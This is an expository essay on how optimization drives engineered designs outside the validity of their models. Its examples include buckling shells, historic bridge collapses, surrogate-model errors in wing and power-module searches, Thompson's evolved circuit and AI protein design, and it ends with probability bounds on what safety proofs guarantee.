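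An optimizer can make a shell safer or more fragile, depending on the options it has. Adding ribs to a thin cylinder generally makes it stronger and less sensitive to flaws than a plain cylinder of the same weight, so a search for strength can also reduce sensitivity to flaws. But NASA notes that ribs running along the cylinder leave it more sensitive than ribs around it, although a perfect cylinder can carry more load with lengthwise ribs. A search that scored only perfect cylinders would therefore tend to pick lengthwise ribs, despite their greater sensitivity to flaws.

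These results narrow premise 3. The large unsafe errors came from scoring a perfect shape that no factory could make, and they shrink when the scored shape includes realistic flaws. But calculations that accounted for initial dents came about twenty years after the first discrepancies in aircraft shells.

### Bridges that outgrew their design rules

Bridge builders usually optimize more slowly than a computer does, by making each new bridge of a successful type a little longer, lighter or cheaper. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents and identified several famous bridge collapses with a common history. According to Brady's summary in *the 30 year failure cycle*, an effect that was secondary in early bridges of each type became the main one as the bridges grew, and the accepted design method didn't allow for it. Sibly and Walker called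 this "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

Four of these collapses, and a later case that other writers have added, look like this:

| Bridge | What had grown | Effect that took over |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Span of cast-iron girders braced with wrought iron, to almost 100 feet (30 m) | The girders twisted and buckled sideways |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Total length of the bridge, but not its individual spans | Sideways force of the wind |
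| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Span of cantilever bridges, to 1,800 feet (549 m) | Compressed steel members buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Narrowness and lightness of suspension bridges | The wind made the deck oscillate |
| Millennium Bridge, London, 2000 | Span and slenderness of footbridges | Pedestrians' sideways steps |

The designers of the Dee bridge had added wrought-iron ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties put extra compression and bending into the cast-iron beams. A short beam could tolerate this, but a long one twists much more easily. The bridge fell just after workers added gravel to its roadbed. Henry Petroski (*American Scientist*, 2004) cites a historian's account that the official who approved the bridge disliked this form of construction and virtually admitted he let it through because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

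The Quebec Bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth Bridge's in Scotland. It collapsed during construction, before it carried any traffic, and 11 of the 86 workers present survived. The steel members that buckled were in compression, like the columns and panels above. A cantilever's own weight also stresses it more as its span grows. If an engineer enlarges every dimension of a structure in proportion, its weight rises with the cube of its size but the cross-section of its members only with the square, so the stress from its own weight rises in proportion to its size.

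The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, destroyed by a wind of 42 miles per hour (68 km/h), is the clearest case of a design that was outside the tested range but appeared to be within it. It had only the third longest suspended span of its day, and Brady notes that its ratio of span to deck depth was similar to that of the George Washington Bridge, which had been open since 1931. An engineer who compared those two figures with earlier bridges would have found nothing unusual. But its span was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington.

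The designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could withstand. They left out how the deck's own motion changes the force. When a deck twists a little, the wind hits it at a different angle, and the changed force can add energy to the next twist. The motion dies away in a heavy, stiff deck but can grow with every cycle in a light, flexible one.

Some engineers had understood the danger a century earlier. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that had collapsed in the wind and added trusses and diagonal cables to hold his decks steady. These worked so well that later designers had no experience of the problem and came to regard the additions as unnecessary. Sibly and Walker describe a general pattern in which designers, over the years, lose sight of the basis of a method and of its "limits of validity". In a safety proof, the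 equivalent would be recording where a world model stops being valid and later deleting that record.

Like thin shells, the steel box girders that failed during construction in Wales and Australia in 1970 were sensitive to small imperfections. Slight departures from flatness and stresses left by welding made their wall plates buckle.

The footbridges swayed but did not collapse. A person's steps push sideways as well as down, at half the rate of the footfalls, or about once a second. The force is slight, and it hardly mattered in older footbridges. Longer, lighter bridges can sway naturally at about this rate, and then each push adds to the last. London's Millennium Bridge had to close three days after it opened in June 2000. According to Petroski, people fell into step with the swaying deck to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Later researchers have argued that walkers can drive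 the motion even without falling into step. Engineers fitted dampers, which absorb the motion, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

A similar thing had happened the year before at the Passerelle Solferino in Paris. Before it opened, that bridge had passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat intended to reveal this sort of weakness. It still swayed by 2 centimetres on its opening day and closed at once. The dancing evidently didn't load the bridge as an ordinary crowd did.

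### How far the bridge pattern holds

Sibly and Walker started from accidents, so their cases show how a neglected effect can bring down a bridge, but not how often going beyond experience leads to failure. Their study leaves out the many bridges that went beyond experience and stood. The Forth Bridge used a type of structure that few engineers of the time knew well, on an enormous scale, and it still carries trains. The George Washington Bridge almost doubled the longest span in the world, and by that measure was a far bolder step than Tacoma Narrows.

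The Tay Bridge is a weak example even of the pattern, because none of its spans was longer than those already built and wind was a familiar load by 1879. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of the force that may have hit it on the night it fell. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. Researchers who later enlarged photographs of the wreckage found many broken attachments, which suggested that passing trains had been shaking a loose structure to pieces. An ordinary safety margin for wind and competent workmanship might have saved it.

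The collapses came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, a pattern that has attracted more attention than it deserves. Sibly and Walker suggested, only as a point for discussion, that the gap of roughly thirty years might be the time it takes one generation of engineers to lose touch with the knowledge of the last. In the 1990s Petroski predicted from this cycle that a major failure would occur around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. No such bridge had collapsed when he reviewed the prediction in 2004, and he counted the two swaying footbridges instead. According to Brady, Petroski leaves out the fatal collapse of a Minneapolis road bridge in 2007 because its cause was undersized connecting plates. Each choice is defensible, but the pattern is hard to refute when there is so much freedom to choose which failures count.

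Many bridges also fail for reasons unrelated to novelty. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* describes an overpass that fell onto a highway in Quebec. The investigating commission blamed missing steel reinforcement in thick concrete slabs, a lack of waterproofing and possible damage during repairs in 1992. People had seen chunks of concrete falling shortly before the collapse.

The long-term trend also counts against the view that building beyond earlier experience usually ends in disaster. If it did, the failure rate should have risen as spans grew several-fold after the late nineteenth century. Instead, bridges fall far less often than they did then, when the United States alone lost dozens in a year. Better steel, inspection and building codes contributed to this decline, as did better theory. Engineers extended their models as they built longer bridges. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge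 collapsed, they began studying how wind acts on long, slender structures, and they gave the replacement bridge the stiffening trusses that the first one lacked.

With cable-stayed bridges, the same process worked without a disaster. As their spans grew in the 1990s, their cables began to vibrate in wind and rain. At the Dongting Lake Bridge in China, the cables swung as much as 4 feet (1.2 m) from side to side. Engineers fitted a damper to one cable, saw that it stayed almost still while the others moved, and fitted dampers to the rest. Petroski worried that such repairs were creating confidence in a type of bridge whose behaviour in wind nobody fully understood, but the repairs did control the motion.

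Engineers could do this because a smaller problem showed up before a larger one. Brady reports similar warnings before each of the collapses that Sibly and Walker describe. Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, wind had caused ripples in the deck of the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge. Crowds made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, years before the Millennium Bridge opened. People missed or dismissed these signs, but an optimizer that jumps straight to a distant design would not produce any.

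## What happened when computer-generated designs were checked

A design that comes straight from a computer search gives no early warnings like those of the swaying bridges, so engineers have to look for its faults in other ways. They can run a simulator on a design that a surrogate chose, or they can build the design and measure it. If s is the surrogate's prediction, m the simulator's result and r the measured value, the total error is the sum of two gaps:

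s − r = (s − m) + (m − r).

The term s − m is the surrogate's error, and m − r is the simulator's. Researchers can calculate the surrogate's error entirely on a computer, and many published checks stop there. A small surrogate error shows only that the surrogate closely matches the simulator. The simulator may still be very inaccurate, and researchers need a physical measurement to determine its error.

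### Wings that the simulator could not score

Yang and colleagues built WingBench to study searches in which the check itself can fail. A wing's score is its ratio of lift to drag, averaged over three speeds between Mach 0.79 and 0.85, and each task sets a low, normal or high load. The surrogate estimates the score in about a second, while the simulator takes about 30 hours of processor time. In each run, an optimizer or AI agent could make up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 simulations, and had to recommend one wing.

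Five conventional optimizers and three kinds of agent sent 6,629 requests to the simulator, and 4,009 of them (60%) returned no score. Most of these failed before the simulator calculated any airflow. It first has to fill the space around the wing with a mesh of small cells, in which it then solves the equations. In 2,730 cases, the meshing program rejected the shape or stopped without a usable mesh. In another 1,251, the flow calculation ran out of time or ended in an error.

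Ordinary wings rarely cause this problem. The program meshed 999 of 1,000 wings from the surrogate's dataset, though all of these had already been through a simulator. About 7% of all the wings attempted for that dataset gave no valid result under any condition. This standard is looser than WingBench's, since one valid result was enough to pass.

The surrogate was trained only on simulations that finished, and it returns a number for any wing, so its output gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one run at low load, an agent chose a wing swept back by 48 degrees with a predicted ratio of 20.6, but the program could not mesh it. After the agent reduced the sweep to 37 degrees, the surrogate predicted 18.3 and the simulator returned 16.0. For the next wing, the surrogate predicted 19.1 and the simulator returned 15.7, so the prediction was 21% too high.

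A separate program that predicts failures might solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 wings, including the failures. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Wings used to test the classifiers | Score |
|---|---|
| Wings held back at random from the same dataset | 0.65 to 0.71 |
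| The most extreme 15% of the dataset, after training on the other 85% | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| 3,840 wings that optimizers proposed | 0.41 to 0.75, depending on load and classifier |

At low load, the three classifiers scored 0.41, 0.52 and 0.50 on the optimizers' wings, so they were useless there. A warning system that works fairly well on ordinary designs may therefore fail on designs that a search produces.

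Simulation results gathered during the search helped much more. Three of the optimizers used the same search procedure, which samples new designs around the best ones so far, and differed mainly in how they used the simulator's results.

| Optimizer | Requests that returned a score, normal load | Valid final wings out of 10 (low / normal / high load) | Average lift-to-drag ratio of valid final wings, normal load |
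|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores simulation results | 26% | 0 / 4 / 5 | 33.2 |
| Uses them to choose among 64 stored designs | 27% | 0 / 4 / 5 | 33.2 |
| Uses them to steer the search for new designs | 77% | 6 / 10 / 10 | 33.0 |
| Does the same with a different search procedure | 62% | 10 / 10 / 10 | 31.1 |
| Uses simulations only, with no surrogate | 28% | 9 / 7 / 6 | 17.0 |

Feedback raised the success rate when it could change which designs came next. Using it to choose among stored designs barely helped, probably because the stored wings shared the same faults. When the optimizer without feedback found valid wings, they were slightly better, but in most of its runs it recommended wings with no valid score. The surrogate's predictions did not distinguish these from the valid wings.

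Before the agents had seen any simulation results of their own, 64 of the 90 wings they recommended received valid scores, compared with 7 to 13 of 30 for each of the four optimizers that used the surrogate. This comparison is imprecise because the agents could inspect the original dataset, while the optimizers instead had 62 earlier simulation results. After four simulations, 87 of the agents' 90 recommendations were valid.

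One kind of agent continued to 32 simulations. At high load, 85% of its first four requests returned a score, but only 62.5% of its first 16 did, while its best wing kept improving. Yang and colleagues say this fits a search that moves into less reliable regions, as premise 2 predicts. The highest score in the study was 34.0, compared with a high of 29.4 under any single condition in the original dataset.

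Yang and colleagues stress that a failure is specific to their simulation set-up and does not establish that a wing is physically infeasible. When they reran the meshing program on 1,913 shapes that had failed, it meshed only one with the usual 81 layers of cells but 605, almost a third, with 129 layers. Time limits accounted for 31% of the conventional optimizers' failures, and a faster computer might have prevented some of those.

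WingBench is therefore good evidence that optimizers move to designs on which an engineer's tools stop working, but weak evidence for premise 3, which concerns unsafe designs that look safe. When a simulation crashes, the engineer knows it and has no result to use in a safety argument. A simulation that finishes with the wrong answer is more dangerous, and nobody tested WingBench's wings in a wind tunnel to check for such errors.

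### Predictions that a simulation contradicted

Power modules contain the chips that switch the current in an electric vehicle. The chips sit on a ceramic plate with copper on both sides, and solder joins the plate to a thicker copper base. As a module cools after soldering, its layers shrink by different amounts, which bends it and puts stress on the brittle ceramic. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) simulated 60 modules with different ceramics and layer thicknesses, trained surrogate models on 48 of them, and used three optimizers to search for designs with little bending, low ceramic stress and little strain in the solder.

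Yeh then simulated 13 of the designs the optimizers found. The surrogate had predicted bending to within 1.1%, but it underestimated ceramic stress, especially where low stress was the goal. Its predictions were 26% below the simulator's values for the designs that two of the optimizers had picked as least stressed, and 13% to 17% below for their best compromises among the three goals.

The surrogate predicted a stress of about 9.6 megapascals for the two least stressed designs, but the simulator gave about 13. One of the original 60 modules had only 10.6, so choosing it would have been better than running the search if the goal was low ceramic stress. The same two optimizers had pushed 82% and 69% of their best designs to within 1% of a limit on some layer's thickness, where the surrogate had few training examples. The optimizer's curse probably added to the error.

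Yeh added the 13 designs to the training data and repeated the search. The stress error fell to between 1% and 3% at the best compromises, but it was still about 10% at the least stressed designs, and another round of new data hardly changed that. The simulator may cause some of the remaining error. Yeh averages the stress over points within 0.1 mm of the ceramic's surface, so a small change in the mesh can move a whole layer of points in or out of the average. When he refined the mesh for four designs, their computed stress changed by between −16% and +15%. He calls all the stress results indicative, and the 26% figure is best read as "a large error in the unsafe direction".

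Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, found a similar failure in electronics. EngiBench is a library of design problems with their own simulators, including one for a circuit that converts one DC voltage to another. The circuit's layout is fixed, but its component values can be adjusted. They trained surrogates to predict the circuit's voltage gain and its ripple, the unwanted variation in the output voltage. They then used the surrogates to search for the best trade-offs between the two and checked the results with a circuit simulator. In all ten runs, the simulated results differed sharply from the predicted ones. The team attributes this mainly to the ripple, which is small for most component values but very large for a few.

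The surrogates in these two studies adequately predicted quantities that vary smoothly, such as bending and gain, but were less accurate for stress and ripple. This is a problem for safety arguments, which often depend on the highest stress or the largest voltage spike.

How a program represents a design also affects whether the design can be simulated. Felten and colleagues used three programs to generate outlines of wing sections, then tried to simulate them. The simulation failed for 30% of the outlines from a general-purpose generator, 1.4% of those from a generator limited to smooth curves, and 3.4% of those from a third generator, whose outlines were nearly all alike. The usual cause was a break in the outline. Such failures come from a poor description of the shape, and engineers can remove most of them without learning any new physics.

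A surrogate can also stay accurate throughout a search. Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026), in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, optimized the pressure in an oil well over time. Lower pressure draws the oil out faster, but it also lets the rock squeeze shut the cracks through which the oil flows. A schedule consists of about 20 pressure settings. Valiyev and colleagues first trained their surrogate on noisy, random schedules, and later replaced these with smooth ones like those an optimizer tries. With the new data, the surrogate's forecasts of total production for the optimized schedules agreed with the full simulator to within a few percent. The larger misses were mostly near the edge of the training data. (*Extending a model to cover a new design* discusses retraining on new families of designs.)

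These studies support a limited version of premise 3. Surrogate models overestimate the performance of designs that optimizers choose, sometimes by a quarter or more, but a simulation reveals the error in a few hours.

### Where the simulator is the weaker link

Yeh's study includes an earlier research group's measurements of how far a real module bent at three stages of manufacture, so it shows both kinds of error for the same quantity. The sign of each measurement gives the direction of the bend.

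| Stage | Measured (µm) | Simulated (µm) | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After soldering to the base | −376 | −308 | 18% |
| After attaching the housing | −195 | −129 | 34% |
| After filling with epoxy | +339 | +287 | 15% |

The surrogate's predictions of the final bend differed from the simulator's by an average of 0.5%. If the simulator's error on new designs is similar to its error on this module, it is about 30 times as large as the surrogate's. A report that gave only the surrogate's accuracy would be true but very misleading. The simulator also underestimated the bending at every stage, so a module that stays within a limit in simulation could exceed it in the factory.

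Yeh tried to reduce the error by calibrating two uncertain features of the model, the solder's creep rate and the housing's construction, to the first two measurements. The error at the third stage then rose from 17.5% to 25%, so he dropped the calibration.

Much of the simulator's error has ordinary causes. The earlier group had not published the exact shape of the housing, and replacing a solid block with a ring-shaped frame in one version of the model cut the error at that stage from 95% to 4%. The program also lacked a full description of how solder creeps and epoxy hardens. A commercial program, used by people who knew the module, came within 6% at all three stages. Nobody has built any of the optimized modules, so their real errors are unknown. Felten and colleagues note that, for simulated benchmarks in general, it is hard to tell how biased a simulator is without physical experiments.

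In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and a laboratory in Shenzhen reported making a material proposed by MatterGen, Microsoft's AI program for generating crystal structures with requested properties. The target was a bulk modulus, or resistance to squeezing, of 200 gigapascals. The material was an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and the sample's bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. Its tantalum and chromium atoms were also mixed at random over positions that the design had assigned to one or the other.

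This is a good result for a first attempt, and an ordinary safety margin would cover the shortfall. But it is a single sample, and the material may not have been new. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later in 2025 that the disordered crystal was a compound first described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the experiment shows little about how accurate the predictions are for new materials.

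### A circuit that used more than its logic

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search that used neither a surrogate nor a simulator. Thompson used a chip of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells, with no clock and no outside components. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task impossible.

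An evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between them. High-scoring strings contributed more to the next generation, with random changes. At five seconds per circuit, the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

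The standard model of such a chip, in which every gate outputs either 0 or 1, does not describe this circuit. A real gate is a small amplifier, and designers follow rules that keep it fully on or fully off nearly all the time. Thompson's algorithm had no such rules, and its intermediate circuits produced waveforms that would make no sense to a digital designer.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The working part of the circuit used only 32 cells. A few of these had no connected path to the output, so under the digital model they could not affect it, but the circuit worked much worse when he held one of them constant. He suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which.

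The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31 °C. Its output began to flicker during the high tone at 43 °C and during the low tone at 23.5 °C. Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, though another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect. Another hundred generations of evolution there restored full performance.

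Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this kind of experiment on a modern chip. They evolved a circuit that pulses at a chosen rate and loaded it into three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different rate. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the rate rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped. For comparison, they ran a hand-designed oscillator on four chips, and its frequency varied by only 6%, from 9.4 to 9.9 megahertz.

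These circuits are the clearest cases of an optimizer leaving a model's domain of validity without any hostile intent. The algorithm was free to use any physical behavior of the silicon. If a safety argument had used the digital model to prove that the unconnected cells could not disturb the output, a verifier would have accepted the proof because it was correct under that model, even though its conclusion was false for the physical circuit.

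The experiments also show a limit of testing. Thompson's algorithm scored circuits using real measurements, so the scores didn't depend on the accuracy of a model. But the measurements covered only that patch of that chip at that temperature, and the circuit stopped working properly soon after it left those conditions. Thompson proposed evolving each circuit on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures. Ordinary chip-design software instead enforces the rules that keep the digital model valid, which excludes the tricks that made his circuit so small.

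### Proteins

Protein designers usually have no trusted simulator to check a surrogate's designs before laboratory testing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and programs such as AlphaFold 2 predict that shape from the sequence. Around 2021, researchers began using these programs in reverse to design proteins. They started from a random sequence, made small changes, and kept those that raised the program's confidence that the chain would fold as intended.

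AlphaFold 2 gave the resulting proteins high confidence scores, but most failed in the laboratory. When bacteria produced them, very little protein stayed dissolved. In *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022), Justas Dauparas, David Baker and colleagues kept the shapes but used a second program, trained on known shapes and their sequences, to generate new sequences. The median yield of dissolved protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 dissolved and 50 assembled as intended.

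The original failure resembles the one in WingBench. AlphaFold 2 was trained on proteins whose structures had been determined, most of which fold and dissolve reasonably well. The training data included few chains that do neither, so the model's confidence was unreliable once a search could try any sequence.

Newer systems do better, though many of their designs still fail in laboratory tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the laboratory results, which measure whether each protein attached to its target.

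| What the model designed | Tested | Bound to target |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Sequences for three new protein shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| Sequences for known small proteins that bind three targets | 189 | 109 (58%) |
| Altered fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |

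Success was much more common when the model altered something that already worked. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, and novelty can't be the only factor, since new sequences for the known small proteins bound in 75 of 88 cases for one target but only 8 of 59 for another. Specialized models had helped to choose which new proteins to make, and about nine in ten of the 322 failed despite favourable computer scores. Their sequences came from SolubleMPNN, which was derived from the program that had rescued the earlier proteins.

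Hit rates also depend on how strictly designers filter their candidates and on what they count as binding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports a hit rate of 22% to 35% for designs by Anthropic's Claude models, which succeeded against 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside firms. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10% to 15%. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data, which would make the designs less novel than they look. Infobae, however, describes two sequences for the same new shape that differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding.

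A protein that fails to bind does no harm, because the laboratory test is there to catch it. One success in nine is therefore excellent for someone who wants a working drug. That rate would be far too low for a safety argument, which depends on the prediction being correct for the particular protein a patient receives. Hit rates also do not measure the more worrying error, which is wrongly predicting that a protein will *not* attach to something else in the body.

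### Strange shapes in familiar regimes

Other computer-generated designs look at least as odd as Thompson's circuit and behave as predicted. In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary algorithm had designed, each resembling a bent paper clip. The designers had used a standard program that solves the equations of electromagnetism for thin wires. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of these antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair.

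Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton did something similar with radio chips, in work published at the end of 2024. Engineers normally build the metal structures on such a chip from regular lines and coils. The group instead divided the area into small squares and used a program to choose which to fill with metal, with a neural network predicting how each pattern would affect radio waves. The patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. The group had several designs manufactured, and their performance broadly matched the simulations. Sengupta also warned that the software makes mistakes that human designers still have to correct.

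Software from Mario Krenn's group found an unexpected way to entangle photons (link their quantum states), and physicists at Nanjing University built the setup in 2024 and confirmed that it works. Krenn and colleagues have also published 50 computer-generated layouts for gravitational-wave detectors. In simulations, these outperform the planned next generation, but nobody has built them. Their optics obey well-tested equations, but detectors this sensitive also pick up faint disturbances, and teams running today's detectors have repeatedly found noise they had not forecast.

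The antennas and chips worked because the equations of electromagnetism relate the field at each point to the fields, charges and currents right next to it. The overall shape enters only when a program adds up these local effects. The equations can therefore be used for a new shape without testing them on it, as long as they have been tested under the local conditions in the design, such as the frequency, material and field strength. Sengupta's group used ordinary metals and insulators at frequencies for which other engineers already designed chips, so the conditions in their strange patterns were familiar.

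An unfamiliar shape and an unfamiliar regime are therefore different things, and either can occur without the other:

| Design | Unfamiliar shape? | Unfamiliar regime? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's evolved antennas | Yes | No |
| Silicon fin 10 nanometres wide | No | Yes, since heat carriers hit the surfaces before they scatter |
| Thompson's circuit | Yes, its wiring was a tangle | Yes, since its gates did not act as switches |
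| Optimizers' wings in WingBench | Yes | Unknown |

For a learned surrogate, however, a new shape is mostly the same thing as an untested condition. The surrogate in WingBench learned from whole wings, so nobody has tested it under the conditions that a new shape presents. This is much of the reason surrogates failed on new shapes while the antennas succeeded.

A new shape can also create a new regime. A random pattern of metal may contain a very narrow gap in which the electric field becomes strong enough to damage the insulator. Air may break away from the surface of a sharply curved wing, and the formulas for turbulence in most flow simulators are much less reliable when that happens. With local equations, an engineer can look for such places by calculating the strongest field or the narrowest gap anywhere in the design and comparing it with the tested range. With a surrogate, the engineer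 has to ask how far the whole design is from the ones it learned from, which is harder to define. (*Choosing designs for which the models hold* compares ways of measuring that distance.)

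## What a safety proof is worth outside the model's domain

According to premise 4 of the argument, a safety proof guarantees only what follows if the model is right about the design. NASA's evolved antennas met that condition, but Thompson's circuit did not. People often can't tell before building a design whether the model is right about it, so they need to know how much assurance a proof gives when the model is only probably right.

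### A correct proof for an unsafe design

Suppose the safety specification requires the aluminium cylinder with a radius of one metre and a wall 1 mm thick to carry 20 tonnes. If the world model is the classical buckling formula, it predicts a strength of 27 tonnes, so the proof succeeds and a verifier rightly accepts it. But NASA's knockdown factor reduces the allowed load to only 6 tonnes, and many real cylinders of this kind would buckle below 20 tonnes. As with the silicon fin, the error is in the model, so checking the proof again, or with a better verifier, would not expose it.

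Competent people have made this kind of mistake when the stakes were high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

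### Splitting the risk

Ord and his co-authors point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has a second part, for the case where the argument fails. For a safety proof, the relevant failure is a design outside the model's domain of validity:

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) × P(inside) + P(harm | outside) × P(outside),

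where the vertical bar means "given". Since P(inside) is at most 1,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | inside) + P(outside) × P(harm | outside).

The proof supplies a bound on P(harm | inside) and nothing else. Suppose that bound is one in a million, the design has a 1% chance of being outside the domain, and the chance of harm there is 10%. The total is then at most

0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. The unproved part makes up 99.9% of it.

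| Proved bound inside the domain | Chance of being outside | Chance of harm outside | Bound on the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 10% | 1 in 500,000 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger has no visible effect on the total risk. Someone would have to be 99.999% sure that the design is inside the domain for the unproved part of the risk to be as small as the proved part. The unproved part matters much less when the proof makes a modest claim. If the proof allowed a 10% chance of harm, the same unproved part would raise the total only to 10.1%.

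Nobody can measure the two unproved numbers precisely, but Ord and colleagues argue that even crude estimates are enough to change the risk assessment. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider that used about 30 steps to bound the risk of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times that bound.

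Other researchers did find a significant flaw in that argument after the collider had been running for five years, but their corrected estimate was even lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw is not the chance of harm. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and says that the chance of a flawed assessment, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100, mostly sets the ceiling on the risk. That is right as a ceiling, but it would be far too high as an estimate because it amounts to assuming that disaster is certain if the assessment is wrong. It would likewise be wrong to assume that every bridge beyond the tested range falls down.

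Machine-checked proofs do remove part of the uncertainty. Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into three factors:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

A verifier brings the last factor close to 1, and Carroll's case for the Core Theory does nearly the same for the first, at least for ordinary objects. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether this model describes this design.

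### A model that may be wrong at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple bound for systems that run over time. Suppose the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right for one step is at least 1 − ε, for two steps at least (1 − ε)², and for n steps at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a system provably meets its specification in the model, it therefore meets it in the real world with at least that probability.

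| Number of steps | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

If each step lasts a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. To keep the guarantee at 90% for a year, ε would have to be about three in a billion.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation of the specification. But it can also be too high. If ε is the chance of error at each step taken alone, rather than the chance given that the model has been right so far, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is 0.90 for 1,000 steps and zero for 10,000.

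A model's errors about a manufactured product are more likely to occur together. If Fourier's law is wrong about a silicon fin in the first second, it is wrong in every later second too. Running the device for longer adds little risk from this source, because the risk depends almost entirely on whether the design was inside the model's domain to begin with.

An engineer could estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with reality for a large sample of ordinary designs. But an optimizer doesn't pick designs at random. Suppose the model is badly wrong about a fraction ε of all designs, and the search is k times as likely to pick one of those as one of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is wrong about the chosen design is

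ε′ = kε / (1 + (k − 1)ε).

With ε = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, this comes to 9%. The optimizer's curse can easily raise k well above 1, though k can also be below 1 if the model underestimates the designs it is wrong about.

In WingBench, the software gave no valid result for about 7% of the wings attempted for the original dataset, compared with 60% of those submitted by optimizers and AI agents. These were missing scores rather than wrong predictions, but a measured ε could shift in the same way when the source of the designs changes.

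Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimization. The same warning applies to ε, but their bound, which they present as a very simple example, does not account for it. An engineer can avoid the problem by measuring ε on designs from the same search, but this requires building and testing them.

### Do models fail exactly where safety matters?

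The chance of harm outside the domain, the other unproved number, depends on what kinds of mistakes models make there. Many people suspect that models fail exactly where safety matters.

Models of failure tend to rest on fewer data than models of normal operation. When a machine pulls a steel bar until it breaks, the instruments record thousands of readings of how the bar stretches but only one of when it snaps. The break also depends on the worst flaw in the bar, while stretching depends mostly on the average metal. Buckling is similarly sensitive to flaws, as the scattered results for nominally identical cylinders showed. Toxicity is even harder to study, because researchers can't give volunteers rising doses until they are poisoned.

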